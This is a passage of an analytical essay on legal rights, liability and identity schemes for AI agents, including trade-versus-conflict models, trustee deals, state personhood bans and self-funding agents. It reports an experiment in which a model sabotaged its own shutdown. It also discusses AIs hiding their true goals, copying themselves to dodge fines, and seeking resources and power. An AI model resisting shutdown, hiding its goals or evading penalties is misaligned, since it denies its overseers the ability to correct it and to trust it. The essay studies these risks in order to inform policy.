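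If attackers keep their earnings, only the prospect of future trades deters them. The figure of 1,667 is then the number of future trades each side must expect at every moment. An AI that expected human work to become worthless in two years would have a reason to attack before then.

Impatience causes a related problem. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting, or valuing later gains less than present ones, would generally just require more rounds, but this is true only for very patient players. If a side values each trade 0.1% less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3,000 to it, which is less than 5,000. A 0.1% chance at each trade that the developer will replace the AI has the same effect, and developers replace their models often. Gains from trade that grow over time would counteract this.

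**Comparable power.** Salib and Goldstein also describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that humans and AIs are equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so peace would leave another 20% to share. If the AIs' chance of winning were 90%, they could expect 72% from fighting and humans only 8%. Peace would still be possible, but humans would get at most 28%, so trade can prevent a war and still leave people badly off.

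Salib and Goldstein accept that giving an AI rights wouldn't protect humans if it could defeat them without losing anything, since it would have no reason to bargain. They want to attach duties to the rights to keep a moderately powerful AI from becoming that strong. The risk of that happening depends on how fast AIs that own property would accumulate more. An AI might have to report how it uses its computing power and get human approval before improving itself. Fines for breaching these duties would depend on how much the breach helped the AI gain power, since it might not have harmed anyone yet.

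Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. Trade could serve that goal. The AI might hire people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself, because computing time used to steer robots can't be used to find primes. This is comparative advantage, the same reason a busy lawyer pays someone else to do her taxes.

The argument for trade works only if the AI's scarcest resource is something people don't need. An AI short of chips would gladly trade energy or medicine with people. An AI short of energy would do better to let people "starve in the dark", as Salib and Goldstein put it. Korinek's model of humans and machines has a similar condition. Some goals also leave no room for trade, such as getting people to stop doing something they value.

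Contract rights for AIs would depend on courts that can still enforce them. A judge who orders an AI to pay needs to know which AI made the promise. If a model runs as 10,000 copies and one breaks a contract, it isn't obvious whether the other 9,999 owe the money. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AIs. The judge would also need to reach the AI's money, which may be in a wallet that only the AI can open.

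These rights would be harder to enforce against humans than against AIs. Critics worry that the rights would be difficult to take back, and Salib and Goldstein reply that people would unite against AI rights if AIs did something terrifying. That is probably true, but a well-behaved AI could also foresee that it might lose everything because of what another AI did. The easier the rights were to revoke, the less reason AIs would have to rely on the promise of them.

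In the model, shutdown and retraining also count as attacks, although they are the main ways developers fix faulty systems. A developer who feared a lawsuit might hesitate to switch off a misbehaving system. Salib and Goldstein expect weaker systems to stay controllable through regulation. They may be right, but getting a regulator's order takes longer than turning off a server. For today's systems, which people can still shut down, this drawback seems to outweigh the benefit of granting rights. The case for rights would be stronger if AIs became hard to control while still needing something from people, but nobody knows how long such a period would last.

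### Would AIs work better for pay?

Salib and Goldstein's second argument is about growth. In *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short version published by Windfall Trust, they compare AI systems that can't own their earnings to serfs and other unfree workers. They cite Markevich and Zhuravskaya's finding that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by 39 to 86% and its total output by nearly 18%. They also cite Kornai's finding that energy workers in planned East Germany were less than half as productive as those in the West.

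They expect unfree AI labour to hold back growth in four ways:

- An AI with goals of its own has no reason to work hard if its owner takes the proceeds.
- It has no reason to invent anything, and its owner may suppress inventions that threaten the owner's business.
- It can't move to the job where it would be most useful, because its owner may not want it there. OpenAI, for example, would hardly let its best model do research for Anthropic.
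- It can't bind itself by contract or pay for the harm it does, so the law can influence it only through its owner.

The comparison with serfs is weakest on effort. A serf wanted a better life before any lord owned him, and no lord could remove that wish, whereas a developer creates an AI's goals in training and can try to change them. If the shop's agent does poor work, a better model may fix that more cheaply than a wage would. For example, a $600 wage would not have improved Luna's memory at Andon Market. Salib and Goldstein reply that current models already adapt their work to protect their goals, and that AIs are harder to watch and punish than people. So the argument applies mainly to AIs that are able to do better and choose not to. No one knows how much of the economy will depend on such AIs.

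The misallocation argument is stronger, but developers already rent their models to almost anyone who pays, so a model that is worth more to a hospital than to a kettle shop can work for the hospital. The argument still applies when the most valuable customer is the developer's rival, as in the OpenAI example.

Salib and Goldstein accept that AI rights would leave people with less at first. They suppose that AIs end up consuming half of all resources, and argue that faster growth would eventually make the remaining half larger than the whole would have been without AI rights. This would take about 72 years if rights raised annual growth from 3% to 4%, or about 16 years if they raised it from 10% to 15%. They propose taxing and redistributing large AI fortunes in the usual way, and paying developers a share of their AIs' earnings so that companies still have a reason to build AIs.

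### Deals through a human trustee

An operator can give an AI agent something to work for without any new law. She pays the 600 dollars to a lawyer who acts as trustee, with written instructions to spend it on computing for the agent if the shop reaches its target. Because the agreement is between two legal persons, the lawyer can go to court if the operator tries to take the money back.

The AI safety researchers Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed deals of this kind in 2025 for AIs that hide their real goals but are still too weak to take over. The AI would reveal those goals, or do honest work on safety, in return for resources later. For a developer, learning that a model is secretly working against it could be worth far more than the payment. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and suggests giving AIs the autonomy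 they ask for, with the long-term aim of bringing them into the legal system.

Trust law makes the arrangement awkward because an ordinary trust has a beneficiary who can sue a dishonest trustee, and an AI can't be a beneficiary. Many US states allow trusts that serve a purpose instead of a person, with a named human to enforce them. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law for states, generally limits these trusts to 21 years. That is long enough for a kettle shop but may be too short if an AI is to be paid only after society has settled how to treat AIs.

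The AI also has to believe the offer. Researchers often test models with invented situations, and Salib and Goldstein describe experiments that told models they would be replaced by systems with different goals. A model that has seen many false scenarios has little reason to trust a real offer. A developer that wants to make deals would therefore need to mark real offers in some way and never use that mark in a test.

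The developer also faces the risk that a model invents a secret goal to collect the reward. Paying only for confessions that researchers can verify would help, but it would exclude the goals that are hardest to detect.

Even so, trustee deals are a less risky experiment than legal rights, because each deal covers a fixed sum and the developer can still switch the model off. If models ignored credible offers, that would also be evidence against the game's assumption that AIs respond to the prospect of trade.

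### Someone to blame

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against AI personhood in 2017. They accept that legal personality is divisible and that a legislature could give some of it to a machine, but they object that people would use the machine to escape responsibility.

If the shop's agent were a legal person, the operator could argue that the agent, not the operator, had sold the faulty kettle. If that argument succeeded, the customer could sue only the agent, which has no money. A court couldn't punish the agent effectively either, since software doesn't fear prison or disgrace.

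Their precedent is the International Tin Council, which governments set up to keep the price of tin stable. It ran out of money in 1985 with huge debts. The English courts held that its member states did not have to pay, because the Council was a separate legal person. The creditors had signed contracts with an entity that couldn't honour them, even though the governments behind it were solvent.

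Unlike the shop's agent, Salib and Goldstein's AIs would have earnings to lose. A fine deters an AI that wants to spend its money on something, whether or not it feels shame. But the AI owns nothing on the day it receives its rights, so a fine can't deter it until it has earned something, and an operator who wants it to take the blame would keep it poor. Lawmakers could require capital or insurance first, or hold the operator liable as well. If the operator is fully liable, though, the customer gains little from being able to sue the agent.

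In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, eventually making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics objected that the idea overrated what robots could do. They also argued that no existing kind of legal personhood fitted robots, because treating a robot like a natural person would give it human rights, while companies and trusts depend on humans to act for them.

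The Commission didn't take up the proposal, and in 2020 the Parliament itself recommended that any new liability law start from the position that AI systems have no legal personality. The letter's point about capability is weaker now that an AI agent can run a shop, though not very well. Its point about the humans behind a company is still relevant, because critics of ownerless AI companies worry about the absence of those humans.

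### Duties without rights

Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors take a middle position in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article. They want AI agents to have legal duties without giving them rights or making them legal persons. Developers would build agents that refuse to break important laws, even when the operator tells them to.

Their main worry is an agent so loyal that it would break the law for its operator. Suppose the operator tells the shop's agent to hire a cleaner at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. A perfectly obedient agent would do it, while a law-following agent would refuse and perhaps offer to advertise the job at a legal wage. The danger is much greater in government, where officials who give illegal orders have always needed people willing to carry them out, because obedient agents could replace those people.

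Salib and Goldstein say their proposal goes further, because courts could take money or freedoms from an AI that broke the law. In their game, duties alone fail because the AI has nothing to lose. O'Keefe and his co-authors want to rely on training, rather than fear of punishment, to make the agent obey the law.

The disagreement is therefore partly about whether training works. If developers can reliably train an agent to follow the law, they don't need to give it property as well. If that training fails, a legal duty won't stop an AI with a hidden conflicting goal, and some outside incentive may help. People can test training now and correct it without asking a court. But laws are often vague, and an agent that misinterprets one may refuse a lawful order or carry out an unlawful one. It may also have only seconds to decide.

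Imposing duties without granting rights also has an ugly precedent. The American slave states punished enslaved people for crimes while denying them the right to own property or sue. If AI systems have moral standing, this comparison is a serious objection to giving them duties alone. If they don't, a duty on an AI agent is closer to a safety standard for a machine.

### What the states have forbidden

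Idaho passed the first US law against AI personhood in 2022. Liebman reports that its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The section also protects the status of companies and other entities that Idaho law recognised before July 2022.

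Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) is more detailed. Under it, governmental entities, including courts and the legislature, "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven categories, including AI and weather. A later legislature could repeal the law. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, argued in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review.

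News reports often wrongly add North Dakota to the list. The original version of its 2023 bill would have denied personhood to AI and corporations. But as Liebman points out, legislators removed that prohibition before passing the bill, and the final law only defines the word "person".

None of these three laws mentions management. In a company with an AI manager, the company, not the AI, is the legal person, so the company seems safe. A company without human owners seems less safe, because Idaho's protection covers entities that the state recognised before July 2022, and a judge might see a new kind of ownerless company as a way of granting AI personhood. The legal scholar Linda Halsey has argued that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of AI-operated corporations.

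Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, an AI system could not "serve as any officer, director, manager" or hold a similar position in a legal entity, and any such appointment would be void. The bill would also declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from marrying, owning property or bearing liability. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told News From The States that courts should hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". Bryson, Diamantis and Grant make the same argument.

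| State | Status | What it does | Would it bar an AI manager? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Denies AI personhood | Probably not |
| Utah | Law since May 2024 | Stops courts and other public bodies from recognising AI personhood | Probably not |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Defines "person" | No |
| Ohio, HB 469 | Pending in June 2026 | Denies personhood, property and company roles | Yes |
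| Missouri, HB 2286 | Introduced for 2026 | Copies Utah's list | Probably not |
| Missouri, HB 1462 | Introduced | Denies personhood, property and company roles | Yes |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 | Denies AI personhood | Probably not, if it goes no further |

The descriptions of the Missouri bills come from the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2286 -- Legal Personhood* and from Fox News. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should regulate* quotes the Oklahoma sponsor, Cody Maynard, as saying that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Tennessee, South Carolina and Washington also had bills pending in June. In September a Kentucky legislator, Adrielle Camuel, announced another. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that the Kentucky bill would also stop people from using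 AI to avoid criminal liability.

Ohio's ban might have limited effect in practice. An owner could name herself as manager and follow the AI's advice on everything, and a court would have to decide whether the AI was then "serving" as manager. Courts also normally let a company's home state decide who may run it, so a Delaware company with an AI manager could argue that Ohio's rule didn't apply, although the bill covers "any" legal entity.

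The Regulatory Review mainly objects that none of the state measures has an expiry date or a process for reviewing new scientific evidence. It suggests that legislators could be required to renew a ban after ten years. This would hardly weaken the bans now, and it would make sense given how unsure researchers are. It would do less to address the argument that giving AIs these rights would be useful, because that argument depends on how AIs behave and could become urgent within ten years.

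The Ohio bill could also block deals through trustees. It would attribute all assets "associated with an AI system" to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. If those assets included the 600 dollars the lawyer was holding for the shop's agent, the operator could claim the money back, and perhaps the developer could too.

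## Who pays when an AI agent causes a loss

A judgment-proof business leaves its victims partly unpaid and has less reason to prevent accidents, because it doesn't expect to pay for them in full. Both problems predate AI, but they become more serious when an AI agent can run a business that has few assets and is hard to trace.

### Too poor to be careful

Suppose the shop's kettles have a 2% chance each year of starting a fire that destroys a building worth 1,000,000 dollars. Testing the kettles would cost the shop 5,000 dollars a year and cut the chance to 1%. This would lower the expected harm (the loss multiplied by its probability) from 20,000 dollars a year to 10,000, so testing is well worth the money.

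But the shop has only 10,000 dollars to lose. Its own expected loss is 200 dollars without testing and 100 with it, so an owner who thinks only of money won't spend 5,000 on testing to save 100. She would need 500,000 dollars at stake before testing paid for itself, because testing lowers the chance of a loss by one percentage point, and 1% of 500,000 is 5,000.

This is the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell (1986) modelled mathematically in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. In the model, poor firms also take up activities they should avoid. Even with testing, the kettle business costs 15,000 dollars a year in tests and expected fires, far more than its profit of 6,000 dollars, but it stays open because its owner bears so little of that cost.

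The numbers so far are based on strict liability, under which the shop must pay whenever its kettles cause a fire. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Testing then removes the whole risk of liability instead of half, so having 250,000 dollars at stake is enough to make testing worthwhile for the shop. But to apply a negligence rule to an AI agent, a court must decide what proper care is, and courts have had little practice at that.

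### Does a fine matter to an AI agent?

In this example a human decides whether to test the kettles. If the AI agent decides, a fine can affect its choice in two ways. The operator may have told it to maximise the shop's bank balance, and it will then treat an expected fine like any other cost. Or it may have goals of its own that need money. In the first case the fine matters to the agent only because of the operator's instructions, and she can remove its effect by rewriting them.

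In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, soniafpearson recounts part of Milei and Harari's dispute over Argentina's bill. Harari asked what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison. Milei replied that bankruptcy or confiscation could deter an agent that values its survival or resources.

Experiments so far give Milei only weak support. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes rival theories of why people obey rules. The economist Gary Becker argued that people obey when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking a rule, while the psychologist Tom Tyler argued that they obey mainly because they regard the authority as legitimate. A small fine may even increase violations if people start to treat it as a price instead of obeying for moral reasons. The paper notes that earlier research had not systematically tested which theory fits language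 models.

*Law in Silico* (2025) found that simulated rates of theft, assault and prostitution fell as the punishments described to the model became harsher. But the model was playing human citizens, so it could have produced this result by imitating how people react to prison, even if it had nothing to lose itself.

Other researchers have used public goods games, in which each player chooses how much to put into a pot that benefits everyone. Humans usually contribute more when players can pay to punish those who give too little. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports no such increase among AI agents, regardless of model size. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), the best models contributed as much as people, but they relied on rewards. Humans punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while no model punished more than 0.88 times per reward.

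*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the most realistic test, in which a partner or finance chief pressed AI agents to change an estimate in an audit, sometimes with a hint about the agent's career. Agents gave way less after the hint than after a neutral message of the same length in every setting, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Most of the closed models recognised the finance chief's hint as a threat and reported it. This is good conduct for an auditor, but it doesn't show whether a penalty for wrongdoing would work, because this threat was meant to encourage wrongdoing. The hints also praised the agent, and praise alone seemed to make agents firmer.

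None of these experiments took away money that an agent had earned and needed. For now, lawmakers have much better reason to expect penalties to work on the people and companies behind an agent than on the agent itself.

### Ways to put money at stake

**Liability for the operator or developer.** Shavell's analysis suggests that making a second party liable works if that party has assets and can control the first party. An operator with 600,000 dollars of her own would test the kettles if she were personally liable, but most owners of small shops don't have that much.

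Suppose an AI agent buys kettles from a dubious factory and they cause fires. The developer of the AI model probably pays, but it can't test the kettles. It can make the model less likely to buy from such a factory, so holding the developer liable for faults in the model makes sense. If it were liable for every loss, it would have to charge careful operators of agents for fires caused by careless ones, unless it could tell them apart.

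A minimum capital law could require every kettle business to hold 500,000 dollars. Delaware's draft bill takes this approach, with the amount still to be set. The owner would then test the kettles, but the shop with 10,000 dollars would have to close, and so would safer small businesses. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that the best requirement is always below the full harm, because the last few dollars of the requirement exclude useful businesses and add almost no care. If the building burns down anyway, its owner still loses 500,000 dollars.

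Suppose the law requires insurance for the full 1,000,000 dollars. An insurer that can check whether the operator has tested her agent will charge about 10,000 a year if she has and 20,000 if she hasn't, ignoring the insurer's own costs. The operator will spend 5,000 on testing to save 10,000 in premiums, which brings her total cost to 15,000. A shop that earns 6,000 will therefore close, as it should, because it earns less than the cost of testing and expected losses.

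If the insurer can't check whether she tests her kettles, the premium is the same either way, and she has no reason to test them. Compulsory insurance can therefore cause more fires. A firm with 600,000 dollars of its own would have tested its kettles without insurance, but may stop once it is fully covered.

An insurer could check some of the precautions that matter for an AI agent, such as spending limits and human approval of new suppliers. Predicting how the agent will behave in an unusual situation would be harder. Insurers usually learn about risk from past claims, but the developer may replace the agent's model before many claims come in.

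Shared models also make AI agents harder to insure. If 1,000 insured shops each have an independent 1% chance of a fire each year, and each fire leads to a claim of 1 million dollars, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or 10 million dollars. If the shops all use one AI model with a hidden fault, the insurer may instead face a 1% chance each year of 1,000 claims at once. The average annual loss is the same, but 1 billion dollars in claims could bankrupt the insurer and leave the victims unpaid.

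The operator could instead post a bond by depositing 500,000 dollars with a third party before the agent starts work. This gives her the same reason to test as minimum capital does, and the agent can't spend or hide the money. But if she could earn 5% on it elsewhere, the bond costs her 25,000 dollars a year, which is more than the expected harm from fires if she did no testing. Bonds make more sense for smaller, more likely losses, such as 2,000 dollars in unpaid orders.

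An agent with no owner would also need to earn the deposit before anyone registered it, as soniafpearson points out, unless somebody lent it the money.

| Remedy | Does the shop test its kettles? | Who bears the rest of a 1,000,000-dollar loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Shop alone liable, with 10,000 dollars | No | Victim, 990,000 |
| Operator also liable | Yes, if she has about 500,000 | Victim, above the operator's assets |
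| Developer also liable | Only if the developer can insist on it | Developer |
| Minimum capital of 500,000 | Yes | Victim, 500,000 |
| Full insurance, insurer can check | Yes | Insurer |
| Full insurance, insurer can't check | No | Insurer |
| Bond of 500,000 | Yes | Victim, 500,000 |

A regulator could also order the shop to test. That works if the regulator knows which precautions are worthwhile, but it doesn't discourage a business that is too dangerous even with those precautions. A public fund can pay victims when nobody else can, as New Jersey's does for some car accidents, but it gives nobody a reason to be careful.

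Shavell suggests that combining remedies would be best, because each has a different weakness. For AI agents, I would start with liability for the operator and insurance that depends on precautions the insurer can verify. People who aren't customers need these protections most, because customers can refuse to buy a product they know is dangerous.

### Which AI did it?

These remedies don't work if the victim can't find anyone to sue. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this "disappearing defendant" from one who is present but can't pay. The two problems make each other worse. If victims can trace only half of all kettle fires to the shop, testing saves its owner half as much, so it is worthwhile only if she has the full 1,000,000 dollars at stake.

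*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives an example set in 2030. A man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and passes work to small, cheap models. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection.

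The police first need what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a link from the act to a human who may be responsible. Banks' checks on their customers serve a similar purpose. Thick identity is harder to establish, because it means picking out a lasting agent with consistent goals from among many copies, versions and temporary helpers.

Arbel and colleagues think the law will need to hold both AI agents and the people behind them liable, because no human can watch every decision an agent makes. They compare an agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder for private reasons. Making Walmart pay might improve its hiring, but the employee could most easily have prevented the crime.

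They use twins called Anna and Betty to explain why it is hard to punish the right agent. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. If both twins are content as long as either succeeds, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her own money before a court can take it. The court must punish Betty in the first case and both twins in the second.

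Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy existed. This suggests that some models treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves, but it doesn't show whether the copies are one agent or several.

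AI agents that can copy themselves can easily avoid fines. An agent with 10,000 dollars that expects to lose a case can transfer the money to a copy of itself under another name, leaving nothing in its own account to pay the fine. The law lets creditors recover money transferred this way, but they have to find the copy first.

Reputations fail in a similar way. Suppose someone opens 100 kettle shops under different names, all run by copies of one agent, and each has a 1% chance of a fire in its first year. At the end of the year, about 99 shops have a perfect safety record, and the agent can close the one that had a fire. The remaining shops look safe to customers, but each is as dangerous as the one that closed. An insurer that sets premiums by past claims would also underestimate their risk.

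### A company built around a key

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans own it and AI systems run it, as in Delaware's AIC, but the A-corp relies much more on digital signatures. It is a legal person, and a public registry records its existence, owners and public keys. Its owners have limited liability unless, for example, they commit fraud or leave the company with too little money.

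An A-corp's owner gives the private key to an AI manager, which can issue narrower permissions to other agents. For example, one agent might be allowed to inspect network settings and another to spend up to 100 dollars. Anything an agent signs with a valid permission counts as the A-corp's act, so investigators can trace a disputed purchase back through the permissions to the A-corp and its owners without having to decide how many agents took part.

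For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on AI agents' need for computing power. If the A-corp holds the money that pays for it, a manager that gives an agent with different goals access to that money may lose everything. The manager will therefore share control only with agents whose goals match its own, and will watch other agents closely. An A-corp whose managers get this wrong will run out of money and close. Over time, the surviving A-corps should behave like single agents with consistent goals, so a fine on the company would reach whatever made the decision.

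*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog article by the same three scholars, applies this to Argentina. The bill there would make an automated company pay for harm from its assets. But the bill lacks a registry of keys or owners, so they argue that a victim may be unable to find out which company's agent was responsible.

### Where the A-corp falls short

A registered A-corp may still have little money. One with 10,000 dollars has no more reason to test kettles than the original shop had. Arbel and colleagues expect suppliers and lenders to refuse to deal with A-corps that couldn't pay for the damage they might do. But the owner of the building that burns down never chose to deal with an A-corp, so there would also need to be rules requiring A-corps to hold capital or insurance.

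Human ownership also weakens the argument about computing power. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the owner can take all the money out as dividends, but suggest that a sensible owner might let good AI managers use some of it for their own goals. Without that arrangement, the agent has little to lose from a fine, because the owner was entitled to the money anyway.

Registering many A-corps is another way to get around the system. A hundred companies with 10,000 dollars each could sell the same kettles, and if one kettle caused a fire, only the company that sold it would lose its assets. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration costs money and that AT&T, the telephone company, hasn't split itself into millions of subsidiaries. A better comparison is *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which they cite on another point. The defendant had divided a New York taxi business among ten companies,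 each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable. An AI agent could do the paperwork for such a scheme much faster than a person could.

Arbel and colleagues want the law to require registration for AI agents that take significant actions in public. The least cooperative agents may never register, but businesses would have to check for registration or share the liability. An unregistered copy of a model would then struggle to buy the computing power it needs to run.

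Fining agents works only if they have to buy computing power from businesses that obey the rules. An agent could rent a server abroad, run on a private machine, keep its savings in a wallet that no court can open, or pay a human to register on its behalf. If it steals computing power, a fine doesn't threaten its ability to run. soniafpearson concludes that such a system would mostly catch agents already inclined to obey the law. That is still useful because most harm may come from ordinary mistakes, but it falls far short of controlling every agent.

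### Identity schemes already in use

Much of the technology the A-corp needs is already in common use. A browser confirms that a bank's website is genuine by checking a certificate signed by a trusted organisation. Companies also use access tokens, which let a program do certain things for a limited time and can be cancelled if stolen.

Several companies now apply these methods to AI agents:

- Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, introduced in 2025, gives agents inside a company their own identities, so that administrators can see and limit what each one does.
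- Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets a shopping agent sign its requests so that a seller can check that Visa has approved it.
- Payment mandates and Ant's agent accounts record which business or person an agent is buying for.

These schemes provide thin identity for agents whose operators want them to be recognised. Arbel and colleagues describe a public registry that would cover agents from every company, but it is still a proposal. Even a registry like this would work better for contracts than for accidents and crimes, because a supplier can refuse an unsigned order, but an agent can break into a stranger's network without signing anything.

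A valid signature proves only that someone had the key. If an agent gives a copy of its key to ten others, all eleven can produce the same signature. The operator can also keep the key and replace the model that uses it. A wholesaler that trusted the old agent would see no difference until the new one made a mistake.

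## Agents that fund themselves and acquire resources without permission

Arbel and colleagues expect fines to work on AI agents that have to buy their own computing power. Few agents do, because an operator normally pays the bill. A self-funding agent pays for its computing with its own earnings. If the shop's agent used the $500 in its secret wallet to rent a server and moved there, it would have to become self-funding before the money ran out, or use computing it hadn't paid for.

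### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for self-funding as an inequality. Over a day or a week, the agent needs:

expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

Suppose the agent uses 20 million tokens (chunks of text that a model reads and writes, not digital money) a day at 2 dollars per million. The model then costs 40 dollars a day. A server adds 5 dollars, so the agent needs 45 dollars a day, ignoring the smaller items. Its 500 dollars would last 11 days.

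Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the agent's daily model bill fell that much and hosting stayed at 5 dollars, the agent would need about 8 dollars a day after a year, and 500 dollars would last two months.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which token prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In another study, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on a second. At the slowest of these rates, the agent would still need about $17 a day.

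The agent's revenue would probably fall too. Suppose it researches 100 product listings a day for online shops at 60 cents each, taking in 60 dollars and keeping 15 after costs. Each listing uses 200,000 tokens, which cost 40 cents. A shop could run the same model itself for that price, but it pays the extra 20 cents to avoid the trouble.

A year later, the tokens for a listing cost 3 cents. If avoiding the trouble is still worth 20 cents to the shop, the agent can charge 23 cents. It takes in $23 a day and spends $8, leaving the same $15 as before. Rival agents would reduce that profit, because any agent with the same costs can make money by charging a little over 8 cents.

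Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives a similar reason to doubt that such a business would last. The best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models, so a company gained little lasting advantage from a fixed level of ability. The agent could keep switching to better models, but then its bill wouldn't fall 13-fold, because that figure applies to a fixed level of performance.

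Falling costs therefore do more for an agent that lives on savings than for one that lives on sales.

Some agents have earned money. Qu and colleagues cite one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That is roughly $29 a day, which is too little for the agent that needs $45 a day but more than enough for one that needs $8. Each post earned about 10 cents on average, and a thousand agents doing the same would have to compete for the same readers.

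Qu and colleagues think benchmark results show that agents can cover their costs on a range of tasks, but they point out that these benchmarks mostly test isolated tasks. A business also has to find customers and cover its costs when it has none. Andon Market had a shop on a busy street but still took in far less than its model cost to run.

### Gifts, speculators and customers

Truth Terminal, the best-known early case, is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey created and connected to an X account. The blockchain analytics company Arkham (2024) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin in July 2024. The chatbot's many posts about a joke religion based on a crude internet meme then led to the launch of a crypto token called GOAT.

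The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that GOAT lost nearly 60% of its price that October after the chatbot Truth Terminal made a typo in a post. The token soon recovered to a market value of $413 million. Ayrey said that he controlled the chatbot's wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity.

Andreessen made a gift, and the people who bought GOAT hoped to resell it for more, so none of them were customers. The market value of $413 million overstates what holders could collect, because selling a large amount would push the price down.

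An agent with a wealthy donor could still keep running without breaking even. At 45 dollars a day, the 50,000 dollar gift alone would cover its costs for three years without any sales, and falling prices would make the money last longer.

Sigil Wen's Conway project, from February 2026, was a more direct attempt at self-funding. TBPN Digest (2026) describes an open-source program, called an automaton, that gives an AI model a wallet and lets it pay in stablecoins. The automaton's goal is to earn enough to cover its costs. It can rent servers, buy web addresses, launch apps and pay for its own model use without a human approving each step. It can also edit its own code and switch to a better model.

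Conway defines an automaton as needing no human operator and adds, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." But a new wallet is empty, so somebody has to put in the first money. According to an analysis carried by the crypto exchange OKX, anyone can download the automaton's code, but the services it needs to run are closed and belong to Conway. Wen bought the servers himself, and Conway can turn them off even if an automaton running on them manages its own wallet.

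Conway can also make money from automatons that earn nothing. If 1,000 people each gave an automaton $50 and none of the automatons found a customer, most of the $50,000 would still go to whoever sold the automatons computing. Conway's sales are therefore poor evidence that automatons fund themselves. The money automatons receive from independent customers would be better evidence.

An automaton that covered its costs would still be only at the second of the four levels that Qu and colleagues describe. At the first level, a human pays for everything. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but depends on one host, so shutting down its server stops it however much money it has. Agents at the third level can start copies of themselves elsewhere, and those at the fourth can also change their methods when markets or rules change.

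Covering its own costs wouldn't make the agent an economic principal either, because someone else may take the surplus. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that makes copies of itself. Each copy can keep its own earnings, all the copies can share a wallet with the developer, or each can pay the developer a kind of tax once its balance passes a set amount. They expect the shared wallet and the tax to appear first, since developers profit from them.

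### Why resources help with almost any goal

In the cases so far, the agent sought money because someone told it to. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources even without being told to. Korinek's model of humans and machines also assumes this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed Omohundro's argument into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. For example, an extra $500 could help an agent that wants to sell kettles or one that wants to cure a disease.

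Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the agent's world as a Markov decision process, a finite set of states with actions that move the agent between them, sometimes with random outcomes. A goal is a reward function, which gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a plan that collects as much reward as possible.

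They define power as the ability to achieve many different goals. To measure an agent's power in a state, they find the best result it could get from there under each of many possible reward functions, then average those results. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets 0.5 on average. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 0.67, so it has more power.

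The proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on, and if it stays on, it can settle in state A or state B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 1 to the three outcomes:

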